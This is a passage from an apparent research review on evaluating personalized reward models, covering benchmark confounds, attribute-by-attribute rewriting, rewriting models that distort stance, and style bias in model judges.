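*Personalized RewardBench* applies some of this reasoning to a benchmark for personalized reward models. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with about five points that the user wanted an answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen reply with these points in its prompt and the rejected reply with instructions to avoid them. Human annotators rated both replies from 1 to 5, and the model rewrote any they found unsatisfactory.

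The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify the chosen reply from style alone. They trained one classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which reveal little about content. They trained another on only five statistics: length, average sentence length, number of sentences, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

| Subject | User's points, chosen and rejected | Helpfulness, chosen and rejected | Accuracy from function words | Accuracy from style statistics |
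|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 4.84 and 1.46 | 4.89 and 4.39 | 65.0% | 62.4% |
| Lifestyle | 4.88 and 1.44 | 4.95 and 4.55 | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Society and culture | 4.93 and 1.49 | 4.97 and 4.30 | 61.4% | 64.9% |

As intended, the replies differ mainly in whether they address the user's points. But the rejected replies are also somewhat less helpful, and style is a modest clue to which reply was rejected. The claim that the replies differ only in personal fit is therefore slightly too strong.

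The researchers also had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase every reply, changing the vocabulary and syntax but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six general reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, within the margin of error of about three points. This suggests that the reward models weren't relying on particular wording, although changes in individual preferences could have cancelled out in the average. The researchers also didn't use the paraphrases to deliberately reverse any difference in length or tone.

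These checks help validate the benchmark, but they do not show what any user vector captures. The six reward models had no information about the users, and the benchmark has only one question per user, so nobody could use it to fit a vector to one person's choices. The users' points are also mostly about content. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which is neither a value in Schwartz's sense nor a preference about presentation.

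The benchmark gives further evidence of a gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the replies it helps produce. The researchers used the same six reward models to select the best of 16 replies and, separately, to train a small language model. The rank correlations between benchmark accuracy and reply quality were 0.26 and 0.37, too weak to distinguish from zero with six models. The least accurate reward model led to the second-best replies in both comparisons.

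### Rewriting one attribute at a time

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used rewriting to separate style from values on a much larger scale. It covered nine features of communication, such as formality, verbosity and humour, and Schwartz's ten values. For each of these 19 attributes, a large Llama model rewrote 68,000 Reddit comments at five levels of intensity, with the aim of changing nothing else. Small models then learned to tell which of two versions had more of the attribute, with at least 98% accuracy.

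The researchers added what these small models had learned to a system that predicts which of two comments will get more votes in a given Reddit community. Average accuracy over 45 communities was 83.7% without either set of attributes, 84.5% with the nine communication features, 84.4% with the ten values and 84.9% with both sets. On a humour forum, the communication features raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and the values raised it by 1.3. On a conservative forum, each set raised it by 0.9 points.

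Values and style thus helped about equally on average, and their combined gain of 1.2 points was less than the sum of their separate gains, so they partly provided the same information. PrefPalette models communities rather than individuals, and values may be easier to detect in a community's preferences than in one person's choices. Still, its five-level rewrites would suit the four-version test, because a user's score rising steadily as a reply became more traditional would be more convincing than a difference between two versions.

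The rewrites sometimes change more than the intended attribute. In the researchers' example for supportiveness, the least supportive version complains that people are joking about a depressing reality, the middle one neutrally notes a common problem, and the most supportive one thanks the writer for raising it. The versions also differ in length, at 57, 18 and 49 words. The small models' high accuracy doesn't rule out such side effects, because a change that always accompanies the attribute also helps them recognize it.

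### Errors from rewriters and judges

Language models can alter a writer's position even when they are supposed to change only the style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The revisions moved the essays in the same direction, which in the researchers' examples was towards supporting the technology. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently. Telling models to be careful may not prevent such changes. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models changed how narrators explained events even when told to preserve the narrators' voice.

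This could explain why, in the Sunday closing example, the traditional reply scored 0.6 points higher than the secular one when both were long, but only 0.2 higher when both were short. The user might care less about stance in casual replies, or the rewriter might have softened both positions when it made them chatty. Rewriting twice would not correct the softening if it happened in only one direction. People should therefore rate the stance of every version. Several raters are necessary, because in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

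The rewriting model also leaves its own marks. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize which of five chatbots wrote a text, and it was 97.1% accurate. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the texts, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was still 91.4% accurate. Stronger rewriting can remove more of the original model's marks. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), accuracy at identifying which of seven models wrote a text fell from 98.7% to 29.0% after style transfer, though the texts remained distinguishable from a set of human ones.

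If one model wrote the traditional replies and another the secular ones, a user who simply preferred the first model's prose would appear to value tradition. One model should therefore write all four versions, with the same number of rewrites for each, and researchers should repeat the test with a second model. Some bias may remain, because a model might write more cautiously when defending one side. Rezk and colleagues had a similar problem when they first used a language model to write the rejected titles for their benchmark. Simple classifiers could detect signs of machine writing, so the researchers replaced those titles with ones that other people had written.

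Judges' style preferences also affect their ratings, so a single quality rating would mix those preferences with their assessment of the stance. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated replies from models trained with P-GenRM, three language models each scored personalized quality from 1 to 5. That score could rise because a reply reflected the user's beliefs or because it was pleasantly written. Rating stance and style separately reduces the problem, but a judge may still rate a warm reply as more sympathetic to tradition than a cold one with the same position.

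High agreement between a model judge and people doesn't remove this concern. The judge in *Personalized RewardBench* agreed with people on 97.5% of pairs, but the replies in each pair differed starkly in whether they met the user's needs. Two users' vectors may produce much subtler differences in stance. Before an exchange test, judges could rate sets of four-version replies whose positions people had already checked. If the judges rated long, formal replies as more traditional than short ones with the same position, researchers could estimate that bias and allow for it when comparing the two users' replies.
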